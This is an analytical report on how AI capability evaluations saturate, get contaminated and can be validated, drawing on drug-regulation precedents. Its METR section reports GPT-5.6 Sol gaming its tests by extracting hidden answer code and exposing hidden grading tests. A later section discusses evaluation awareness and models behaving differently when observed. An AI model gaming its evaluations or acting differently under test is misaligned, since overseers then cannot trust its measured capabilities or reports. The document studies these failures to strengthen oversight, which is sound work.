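On the main measure, four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). That is no sign of a benefit, but the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a modest hindrance) to 2.62 (more than twice the success rate).

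The range is so wide because few people finished. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the 6.6% rate they saw without AI, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 350 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Giving people more time in the laboratory might reduce that number, because more of them would finish, but the trial would take longer.

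GPT-5 came out on 7 August, with 12 sessions of the trial left. Hong and colleagues gave it to the AI group immediately and added Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five sessions. They could do this because they were testing access to the best current models rather than any one model. Changing models partway through therefore did not invalidate the trial, though the result is an average over older and newer models.

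The paper was published on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. By then, the lead on Epoch's index had changed at least four more times since GPT-5's release, and the best score had risen from 150 to almost 156.

The trial can't show that those later models help novices no more than the earlier ones did. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst frontier models could do. They note that newer systems built for biology make fewer errors and that people are getting better at using AI. A single release could remove some of the obstacles they saw. In the cloning task, for instance, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, which a later model might get right. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because it is easier to learn a manual technique by watching someone do it.

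Mid-2025 models already outperformed experts on written biology benchmarks, yet novices who used them were no more likely to complete the core tasks. A higher benchmark score in 2026 is therefore weak evidence on its own that a model gives beginners more practical help. Finding out whether it does would require another trial.

That trial would be easier to set up than the original because researchers could reuse the tasks and scoring rules, and they would have realistic completion rates for deciding how many people to recruit. The internet-only group used no AI model, so its results could serve as a rough baseline, although new participants might differ from the old ones. But the original laboratory sessions ran for eight weeks, a week longer than the median leading model keeps its lead. By the end of a trial that long, the models tested will usually have lost the lead.

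## How evaluations saturate and what a saturated one still shows

The second half of premise 3 is that a test such as the agency's saturates before later models arrive. Saturation happens one question at a time.

A question separates two models only if one gets it right and the other wrong. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested twelve models on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, counts the pairs of models that each question separates. If *k* of the twelve models answer correctly, the count is *k*(12 − *k*), out of 66 possible pairs. A question that six models get right separates 36 pairs, one that eleven get right separates 11, and one that they all get right separates none. A third of the questions accounted for 68.9% of the separations. As models improve, more questions become ones that they all get right, which effectively shortens the test.

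### Saturation and its lookalikes

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if the best models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows in practice. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) instead puts saturation at frontier scores above 90%, and also defines it as the point where the spread of scores among models of the same period approaches zero.

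FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, once looked stagnant. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a record of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, one problem ahead of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The test could not separate the two models, but it had plenty of room to measure a better one, so a regulator whose test stagnates in this way can wait for better models.

Contamination occurs when a model sees a test's answers, or something close to them, during training. The model can then score 100% without the ability the test is supposed to measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities. But the company was concerned that models had already seen old vulnerabilities, so it built a second version from ones that were at most three months old. Astra scored 39% on that version, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary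 by the technology company noze. The newer vulnerabilities may be harder. But if contamination explains much of the drop, the original test had not saturated in any useful sense, and it needs new questions rather than harder ones.

Errors in a test can make scores level off below 100%. If a third of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model scores about 67%, and the best models will cluster near that score. FrontierMath was close to this case in May 2026, when Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

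### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score on a benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and estimate how large a gap between them could arise by chance:

SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / *n*]

Here *n* is the effective number of questions. Dividing the actual gap by this standard error gives *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and the index is exp(−*R*²). If the top five models have identical scores, *R* is 0 and the index is 1. If the gap is large compared with chance variation, the index is close to 0. The paper calls an index of 0.9 or more very high, 0.7 to 0.9 high, 0.3 to 0.7 moderate, 0.01 to 0.3 low, and anything smaller very low.

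Suppose the best model scores 0.92 on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 0.90. The top of the fraction is 0.92 × 0.08 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.1636. By default, the paper uses the square root of the number of questions as *n*, so 400 questions count as 20. The standard error is then 0.090, *R* is 0.22 and the index is 0.95, which is very high. If all 400 questions count, the standard error falls to 0.020, *R* rises to 0.99 and the index is 0.38, which is moderate.

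A textbook calculation would use all 400. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise almost never count as saturated. The square root is a practical compromise, not an estimate of the real noise, which also depends on factors such as prompt wording.

The choice matters a great deal. The paper gives the inputs for five benchmarks, which is enough to recalculate the index with every question counted:

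| Benchmark | Questions | Index in the paper | Index with every question counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 0.99 (very high) | 0.70 (on the border of high and moderate) |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.92 (very high) | 0.14 (low) |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 0.77 (high) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 0.55 (moderate) | below 0.01 (very low) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 0.22 (low) | below 0.01 (very low) |

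None of the five keeps its label. When Akhtar and colleagues made the same change for all 60 of their benchmarks, only 11 (18.3%) stayed in the same band. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. So the index is a reasonable guide to which of two benchmarks is closer to saturation, but its labels mean little on their own.

The index also leaves out the half of the definition that concerns the ceiling, because the paper treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its top models score only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues themselves describe as stagnation.

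*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores 158 benchmarks separately on how well they separate models and how much headroom remains. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, scores 0.69 for separation and 0.12 for headroom, while Humanity's Last Exam scores 0.66 and 0.63. The separation score covers every model with a reported result, including weak ones, so it doesn't show that AIME still separates the best models. But a regulator choosing a test to validate would want both scores, and headroom is the better guide to how long the test will last.

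### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had a high or very high index, and 14 of those were very high. The sample consists of widely used text benchmarks, many of them from developers' reports published up to November 2025. "Nearly half are saturated" is a fair summary of the paper's result, but the count depends on the square-root rule. Counting every question would remove MATH-500 and LiveCodeBench from the 29.

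Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often (54.5% of those more than 60 months old, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous 24 months), but the trend was not statistically significant. It may understate the effect of age, because Akhtar and colleagues left out benchmarks without reasonably current leaderboards, and people tend to stop updating a leaderboard once the benchmark is saturated.

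For premise 3, the first of those percentages matters more than the trend. If about four in ten benchmarks saturate before they are two years old, a regulator that needs three years to validate a benchmark will often finish after it has saturated. Still, more than half of the young benchmarks had not saturated, and neither had a fair number of the old ones.

In a joint analysis of many properties, a test's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because more questions mean a smaller standard error, which lowers the saturation index even if the scores stay the same.

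The paper found no evidence that keeping test questions private protects against saturation. It treats this as evidence that secrecy alone doesn't help, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show whether privacy helps a lot or not at all. Four benchmarks drawn at random from this sample would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time, so even if none of the private ones had been saturated, the result would have just missed the usual 5% threshold for significance. Privacy is mainly a defence against contamination, and it can't prevent saturation that happens because models have become good at the task.

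Benchmarks written by experts seemed to stay unsaturated longer than others of similar age, and the paper cites ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests, as one that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. Later scores have made that example outdated. OpenAI claims 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, one of the newer and harder versions, but that figure depends on the harness, and noze contrasts it with an independent measurement of 63%.

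OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the test, meaning that this one model scores near the ceiling. Akhtar and colleagues use the word differently, for a test that can't distinguish the top five models. But one model near the ceiling is enough to limit the test's use to a regulator that has to assess that model. The test can still show that Astra is ahead of the others, but not how far ahead, and it has no room to measure Astra's successor.

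### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 5% to 97.6%

In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) advise making new benchmarks very hard, with frontier models initially scoring between 0.1% and 10%. They consider a benchmark already dead if the top model scores 80% at launch.

FrontierMath Tier 4 followed this advice. Professional mathematicians wrote its 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to the news site QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The record then rose as follows:

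| Model | Score | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch, July 2025 | about 5% | original set |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original set |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original set |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 97.6% | corrected set |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* replaced the old version on 12 June 2026. The update addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and left 43 problems in Tier 4. But the correction explains little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were unsolvable as marked, the launch models' 5% score would rise only to about 9% with those problems removed.

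Contamination is a more serious worry, because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to the problems and solutions for 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems Epoch used for scoring. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it didn't. The difference is not statistically significant, and a leak would have produced the opposite pattern. This is reassuring about GPT-5.4 Pro but can't rule out a leak that affected Astra.

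Tier 4, where scores started at about 5%, could be used to rank the best models for about 14 months. That period is *H* in the original argument for anyone who began validating the test on the day it came out. A three-year validation would have finished 22 months too late. If validation had taken four months, which may be feasible for a narrow claim, ten months of use would have remained. Making the test very hard kept it useful for longer, but only long enough for a regulator that works quickly.

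Astra's 97.6% on Tier 4 also left open how well it could do on harder problems. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, then tested five AI systems on 68 problems that were still unsolved in August 2026. Each system had a budget of $300 per problem to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Astra solved two problems (3%). With that budget, the limit of its ability therefore lies somewhere between problems that take experts weeks and problems that no expert has solved. The Tier 4 score could not have shown this, because a model that solved half of the open problems would have scored much the same on Tier 4.

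### METR's ceiling

METR's time horizons have saturated in another way. To estimate a 50% time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. Of the 228 tasks in its suite, only five take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and in May 2026 it gave only a lower bound of 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview.

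Five tasks are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Suppose a model would complete exactly half of a very large collection of such tasks. If testers picked five at random and scored each as a pass or a fail, more than a third of the time the model would pass at least four or at most one. Running the same five tasks again would not help much, because the uncertainty comes from which tasks METR happened to have.

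An evaluation can saturate before scores reach 100%. Models with true horizons of 20 and 60 hours could both score "at least 16 hours", although the difference might matter a lot to someone deciding how closely to supervise them. That result is still enough for a regulator to apply a rule covering any model with a horizon above eight hours, but it can't show that a model is below a 40-hour limit.

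### Presence and absence

Safety claims in general have this asymmetry. Suppose a model breaks into 99 of the agency's hundred programs, all of which have known security holes. The agency can conclude that the model can exploit known holes. It can use the test to make the same finding about every later model, and the finding doesn't get weaker because other models also score 99. But the agency can't conclude that the model is unable to do something more dangerous, such as find holes that nobody knew about, because a model that could do this and a model that couldn't would both score 99.

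Before the test saturated, a low score gave some reassurance. A model that failed on half of the known holes was unlikely to be good at finding new ones, provided that the testers had given it good tools and enough time. Now that models find nearly all of the known holes, their scores no longer give that reassurance.

How much the agency loses depends on what level of capability is dangerous. If exploiting known holes is enough to justify restrictions, the test can still separate models above the threshold from those below it long after it has stopped ranking the best ones. If the threshold is well above the hardest program in the test, the test can't be used to clear a model once models master it. Developers who want to release a model usually need to show that a dangerous capability is absent, so the evidence they need is the first to be lost. The agency might then have to add harder programs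 or find other evidence that the model is safe, such as effective safeguards.

Even the finding that a capability is present assumes that the test is sound. Astra's 100% on the original ExploitBench could partly reflect memory of old vulnerabilities. Astra scored 39% on the test of recent vulnerabilities, but OpenAI says that it discovered and used two previously unknown ones during that test. Memory can't easily explain those discoveries, so they are better evidence of a dangerous capability than the perfect score on the original test.

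The scoring rule can also determine whether a test looks saturated. On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how software functions without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks on the first attempt and 99.2% within four attempts. The first-attempt score leaves more room to compare Astra with later models, but the four-attempt score is closer to what an attacker could achieve, because attackers can usually try again.

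A saturated test can also be used to check for regressions. El Filali and Bedar describe developers rerunning a test after changing a model to make sure they haven't broken anything. The best models all score above 90 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but if a small model suddenly loses 20 points on it, something has gone wrong. A regulator could use a similar check to show that a routine update hasn't damaged a model's ability to refuse dangerous requests.

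A test that the best models have mastered can still separate weaker ones. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds that Indian models do best on MMLU and MATH-500, for which the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report scores. The paper cautions that developers may also drop a test because of its cost or to make themselves look better, so a missing score doesn't prove that the test is saturated. A regulator that wanted to compare the two groups on these tests would have to run the tests itself.

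### Reading the answers instead of the scores

Two models may reach the same perfect score in different ways. One might solve a task directly while the other makes several mistakes and corrects them. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and several other institutions, tests whether such differences reveal how capable the models are.

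The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They used the models from one half-year as references and tried to predict the ability of eight models from the next half-year. They did this for two half-years in turn. A question counted as saturated if the three best reference models all got it right. The prediction methods received only transcripts in which the new models had solved saturated questions, so the methods could not use differences in score. The researchers then checked the predictions against the new models' performance on harder questions, measured with item response theory, a family of statistical models that places question difficulty and model ability on one scale.

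The best method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs. Its mean squared error was 0.26, against 1.37 for a baseline that assumed every new model was as capable as the average reference model. That baseline is easy to beat because new models are usually better than the average model from the previous half-year. A baseline that added the normal rate of progress would have been a fairer comparison. Among individual domains, the improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

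The method is less accurate without the full transcript, especially for the agency's kind of test. In cybersecurity, the error rose from 0.20 to 0.75 when the researchers hid the models' reasoning and to 0.79 when they hid their tool use. Developers of closed models usually don't show the reasoning to outsiders. With the reasoning hidden, the method still beat the baseline for all six closed models the researchers tried, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but only on coding tasks.

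In the main experiment, the predictions did not get worse as new models moved further beyond the references. But they failed badly on mathematics in early 2025, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared among the models to be predicted. The mean squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for three other models from the same period. The method underestimated all five by 2.1 to 3.0 units on the ability scale, so a regulator relying on it would have underestimated the new models just when their abilities had jumped. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only roughly halved the error.

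## Validating the method instead of each model

A regulator could validate its test once for a stated class of models, then run a short verification on each new model to check that it belongs to that class. This could guard against surprises like the first reasoning models. If a model passes, the regulator relies on the original validation; otherwise, it does more work before using the score.

Whether that works for the agency with the hacking test depends on what exactly the agency validates and how often a new model violates an assumption behind the validation.

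### What the agency would validate

A fixed list of a hundred programs would be a poor thing to validate, because the agency would have to replace the programs as models mastered them. It would do better to validate a procedure with five parts:

- A rule for producing test items, such as "programs whose security holes became public in the last three months and took a professional one to three days to exploit".
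- The elicitation, meaning the instructions, tools, time and computing budget that testers use to draw out what a model can do.
- The scoring, including what counts as a break-in and what counts as cheating.
- The uncertainty, meaning how testers calculate the margin of error and which sources of error it covers.
- The permitted claim, such as "with these tools and this budget, the model breaks into fewer than 10% of programs of this kind".

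The claim belongs on the list because the same score can support different claims. In *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026) give the example of two models scoring 62 and 58 on the same test. If both models used the same harness, the scores are evidence about which model is better with that harness. If each model used a harness built for it, the scores compare two complete systems, and the four-point difference may have nothing to do with the models. Zhu and colleagues want evaluators to state beforehand what they are comparing and what they are holding fixed.

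Verification has to begin with a check that the setup is the one the agency validated, because a setup is hard to keep fixed and differences in it can change the results. A provider's content filter can block a request before the model receives it, and a test that records only final answers will count that as a failure by the model. Identical copies of a model can also give different outputs when they run on different software, and in a long task one small difference near the start can change everything after it.

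METR has already relied on an earlier finding in roughly this way. It had concluded that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to create a risk of automated AI research or of models copying themselves and operating out of control. When OpenAI built GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged it to be an incremental improvement, with no risk-critical changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it was able to act on. METR also ran its time horizon test, which gave 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. The earlier conclusion was an expert judgement and not a validated method, but a regulator would need to take the same steps of defining a class of models, stating what would take a new model out of it, and checking whether any of that applies.

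### Blood tests

Drug laboratories have had a system like this for years. They measure drug levels in trial patients' blood, and regulators rely on the results. ICH's *Bioanalytical Method Validation and Study Sample Analysis* (2022), a guideline from the international body that harmonises drug regulators' technical requirements, calls for a full validation when a laboratory sets up a method. The laboratory has to show, among other things, that the method is accurate and repeatable, that other substances in the blood don't interfere, and the range of concentrations in which it works.

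If the laboratory later changes the method, it can do a partial validation, which ranges from a single check of accuracy and precision to nearly a full validation. Changes that require one include moving the method to another laboratory, replacing the detection system, changing the concentration range and switching from rat plasma to mouse plasma. The results must meet the same criteria as in the full validation. If they don't, the laboratory must investigate and validate further.

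The laboratory also checks each batch by including samples with known concentrations. For one common family of methods, at least two-thirds of these samples must measure within 20% of the correct value. An AI tester could do the same by including an older model with a well-established score in every round of testing. If a model that always scores about 60 suddenly scores 75, something in the setup has changed.

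The drug that the method measures stays the same throughout. A new patient doesn't require new validation, and the guideline generally treats blood from people of different ages, sexes and ethnic groups as the same material. In the agency's test, hacking skill corresponds to the drug and the model to the blood. A routine update would be like another patient, and a model that works in a new way would be like another species.

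The comparison is weakest here. Laboratory staff know whether they have rat or mouse plasma, but AI evaluators have no agreed classification of models for deciding when evidence from one kind stops applying to another. The agency would have to define its class of models by features it can check, such as the three METR used, and it might choose the wrong features.

The laboratory guideline excludes biomarkers and covers only how much of a drug is present, not what that amount does to the patient. An AI test validated in the same way would measure what a model can do, but not how much harm people would do with it.

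### Flu strains and planned updates

Flu viruses change, so manufacturers update the strains in their vaccines almost every year. In the United States, the maker of a licensed flu vaccine can do this without running a new trial to show that the vaccine prevents flu. The manufacturing process and the quality tests stay fixed, though laboratories need new reference materials to measure the dose of each new strain.

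The best AI equivalent is the rule for producing test items. Each year the agency could use the same rule to replace its hundred programs, then check the new set's difficulty without repeating the whole validation. But researchers also measure each winter how well the flu vaccine worked, and in some years it works poorly because the circulating virus doesn't match the vaccine. AI testing mostly lacks this kind of measurement, so a regulator could keep renewing a test by the same rule for years without learning that the rule had stopped working.

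The FDA can also approve some changes to medical software in advance. The manufacturer of a device that uses AI can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, and what the risks are. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The device's intended use and the tests each update must pass stay fixed.

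An AI regulator could copy the FDA's approach almost directly by publishing a list of model changes that need only verification, with the checks and pass marks for each. But it would know less than the FDA does, because device manufacturers plan their own updates, while the regulator would have to guess what other companies will build. Developers could help by declaring their changes before each release.

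The amount of checking could also depend on the risk. FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), draft guidance on AI models that supply evidence about drugs, recommends stricter checks and pass marks for models that pose more risk in their context of use. By that standard, a routine update to a model with no internet access would need lighter verification than a new model that will run unsupervised.

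### One locked tool for many drugs

AIM-NASH, software that helps pathologists score liver biopsies, is the most interesting of these precedents because its evidence had to carry over to drugs that weren't used in building it. Its developer, PathAI, trained it mainly on biopsies from trials of a few types of drug. According to PathAI's *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*, the company then tested it on more than 200 biopsies from two other trials, which involved four types of drug, including three that were not in the training trials.

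PathAI had set a pass mark in advance. Because pathologists often disagree about these biopsies, the software only had to agree with the experts' consensus about as well as pathologists agree with each other, with a small allowance. On scarring, the software's agreement with the consensus was 0.70, compared with 0.65 between pairs of pathologists, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. It also did better than the pairs on the other three features.

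The agency could run the same kind of experiment by developing its hacking test on models from three companies, fixing every detail, and then trying it on models from a fourth company and on models released later. That would provide direct evidence about premise 3, and the agency could collect much of it from existing models. It would still provide little evidence about a kind of model that nobody has built yet.

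The EMA qualified AIM-NASH only as an aid to a single central pathologist, who accepts or rejects each score, and only with slides from one model of scanner. The EMA describes the software as locked, meaning that nobody can modify or replace its machine learning model. After a major change, the developer might have to seek qualification again. The agency has no procedure for approving smaller changes, so any drug company that uses an altered version has to document the changes in its own application.

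AIM-NASH is fixed and the drugs vary. In an AI evaluation, the test should likewise be fixed while the models vary. Many evaluations use a language model to grade the answers, and that grader is part of the test, so it should stay fixed too. If its developer updates or withdraws it, the agency loses a validated part of its method. An agency that expects to use a method for years should therefore pick a grader it can store and run itself.

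No procedure removes one difference between drugs and AI models. A new liver drug can change the tissue in ways that confuse the software, but it can't search the software for errors and exploit them, as an AI model might do with its evaluation.

### What has to survive a change of model

The old evidence applies to a new model only if five assumptions hold. The table pairs each assumption with a check. The times are rough estimates for a team of six experts who use the agency's hundred programs and have the model, the money and the developer's cooperation from the first day.

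| Assumption | Check on the new model | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| The scoring is still correct | Experts re-mark a sample of transcripts | 2 weeks |
| The test still measures the same construct | Compare scores on old items and newly made ones | 2 to 3 weeks |
| The elicitation is adequate | Repeat part of the test with the developer's own harness | 1 week |
| The range is sufficient | Count how many of the hardest items the model fails | a few hours |
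| Behaviour in the test represents behaviour in use | Compare the results with records of real use | weeks before release, months after it |

Team members can run the checks in parallel, so they could finish all but the last in about three weeks. The median leading model stays in first place for about seven weeks, so verification at this speed would usually finish while the model was still the best available.

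### Scoring and GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that METR would use to grade its work.

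The time horizon then depended almost entirely on what METR did with those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

None of these treatments is obviously right. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Marking it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this strong. METR does not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

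This case lends some support to the view that validation can't carry over to new models, because it shows that a single release can upset a method that had worked for years. But METR caught the problem, as verification is meant to do. Its standard rule gave an ordinary-looking answer of 11.3 hours, and a tester who had skipped the check would have published it.

Despite the failure, a regulator could still conclude that the model's horizon is above four hours, because even the low end of the lowest estimate is five. This assumes that METR caught most of the cheating, since any it missed would have counted as success. Whether the horizon is below 40 hours depends on which of the three treatments is used, and the method can't settle that until someone closes the loopholes and reruns the tasks.

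METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct, but this evidence is different in kind from a measurement by METR, and less independent. METR says the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

If a model breaks into the scoring system instead of attacking the program it was given, it has failed the task but shown that it can hack. The agency would have to decide before testing whether that counts.

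Scoring can also go wrong without cheating, and some of these simpler errors are quick to find. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites an audit in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks in an airline booking test. Running a do-nothing agent takes an afternoon, and every verification should include it.

Agreement between graders is trickier, because the raw percentage can be misleading. Suppose the automatic scorer and a human expert each pass 90% of attempts. They would agree 82% of the time even if they passed attempts at random (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree 90% of the time, the agreement corrected for chance is:

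(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

Caban proposes a minimum chance-corrected agreement of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a model may be deployed, so a scorer with 90% raw agreement would fall far short. In his survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents, 26 reported no chance-corrected figure. He chose the papers to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so the share across the field may be lower.

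The two-week estimate comes from this check. If two experts each mark 200 transcripts at 20 minutes per transcript, each expert works 67 hours. Even then, the 0.44 figure would have a margin of error of about 0.23 either way. That is precise enough to reject a bad scorer, but the agency would need more transcripts to be confident that a score just above 0.80 was a real pass.

### Whether the construct is the same

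Contamination can stop a test from measuring hacking skill even if the scorer correctly identifies every program a model broke into. To check for this, the agency can make new programs by the same rule and compare scores on the old and new sets. If an expert needs two days to prepare each program, four experts can make 20 in two weeks, and running and checking them takes a few more days.

Twenty new programs are enough to detect only large problems. If a model scores 90% on the hundred old programs, chance is unlikely to explain a score of 60% on the new ones but could easily explain 75%. So the check would have caught a drop like the one on ExploitBench, from 100% to 39%, but might miss a model that remembered a handful of answers. The comparison is also valid only if the new programs are as hard as the old ones.

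Testing the same skill with a second method would help. Weidinger and colleagues recommend combining several instruments because none is perfect. If the new model scores much better than its predecessor on the hundred programs but is no better at breaking into a realistic company network, the agency has reason to doubt that the hundred programs measure the skill well.

Sometimes a new model shows that the designers of a measure misunderstood it. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out, and it scores both whether players finish and how few actions they need. Its designers expected efficiency to keep separating people from AI systems, because they thought an AI might need far more exploration to solve a game. But with one of the two harnesses they tried, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6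 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now reports that frontier models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. The scores remain accurate, but anyone who had validated the claim that efficient play is distinctively human would have to withdraw that claim.

### Elicitation and two scores for GPT-6 Astra

Astra also has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3. Its best score was 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which gives every company's models the same simple interface, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long conversations so that the model can continue them. In the Standard harness, the model has to rely on the notes it writes for itself.

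The amount of reasoning the testers allowed also mattered, but less than the harness did:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra scored higher with no reasoning effort than it did in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The advantage ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to more than 80 at low effort, so a regulator would have to run the other harness rather than test a model in the Standard harness and add a fixed correction.

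ARC Prize treats the two results as answers to different questions and plans to publish both. The Standard harness shows how models compare when they all use the same interface. The adapter shows how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. Both measurements are reasonable, but comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which is still a large improvement over 7.8% but far below the maximum score.

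The agency should choose a score based on the claim it wants to make. To claim that a model can't do something dangerous, it needs the highest score it can get, because customers will have the developer's features and attackers will look for anything that helps. An agency that cleared any model scoring below 80% would have cleared Astra on the Standard harness and been wrong by a wide margin. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

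The problem was visible before Astra. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) reported that preserving GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and compressing its conversations tripled the company's scores. The model solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same conclusion.

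Money is a bigger obstacle to this check than time. One run of Astra at maximum effort cost ARC Prize about $26,000 with the Standard harness and $17,000 with the adapter. The agency could limit the cost by running both harnesses on 30 of its programs and repeating the full test only if the results differed by more than a preset margin. Setting up an unfamiliar harness would probably take most of the week. Developers can shorten the setup by providing a guide, as OpenAI did for its harness when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

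Better elicitation can make the other checks harder. The adapter works partly by preserving reasoning that ARC Prize cannot read, so ARC Prize could not see part of how the model achieved the best score. An agency checking for cheating would need the developer to share that reasoning, as OpenAI did with METR.

### Range

Checking the range takes only hours because the agency already has the results and just has to see whether the model still fails a fair number of the hardest programs.

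The laboratory guideline has a similar rule. If patients' samples unexpectedly cluster at one end of the range, the laboratory has to stop and adjust the method before continuing. When a sample is too concentrated, the laboratory can easily dilute it and multiply the result to correct for the dilution. Testers can't do the same with a model, because giving it less time or fewer tools would change what the test measures, so the agency has to extend the range with harder items.

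Uncertain scoring can make it unclear whether a model is within the range. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon is below the 16-hour limit of METR's tasks if cheating counts as failure, but far above it under either of the other ways of scoring cheating.

A method with an acceptable average may still work less well in part of its range. In PathAI's final validation study, pathologists who used AIM-NASH judged scarring about as well overall as pathologists who worked alone. But for biopsies that the reference readers had placed at the mildest of the four stages of scarring, the AIM-NASH users agreed with the reference only 34.7% of the time, compared with 60.0% for the pathologists working alone. The AIM-NASH users did better than the other group at the third stage. An agency with a threshold in mind should therefore check its method's accuracy near that threshold rather than rely on an overall figure.

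### Behaviour in the test and in use

The last assumption is the hardest to check. A model with evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested, may behave differently in the test than with ordinary users, so a good result might not carry over to real use. METR reports that GPT-5.6 Sol showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the evaluation environment.

This matters much less for some claims than for others. A successful break-in is still good evidence of capability, since a model can't fake one if the scoring is sound, but a low score might mean that the model performed below its ability. The problem is greatest for claims about what a model tends to do, such as whether it follows its instructions when it seems to be unobserved, because the tendency itself may depend on whether the model treats the situation as a test.

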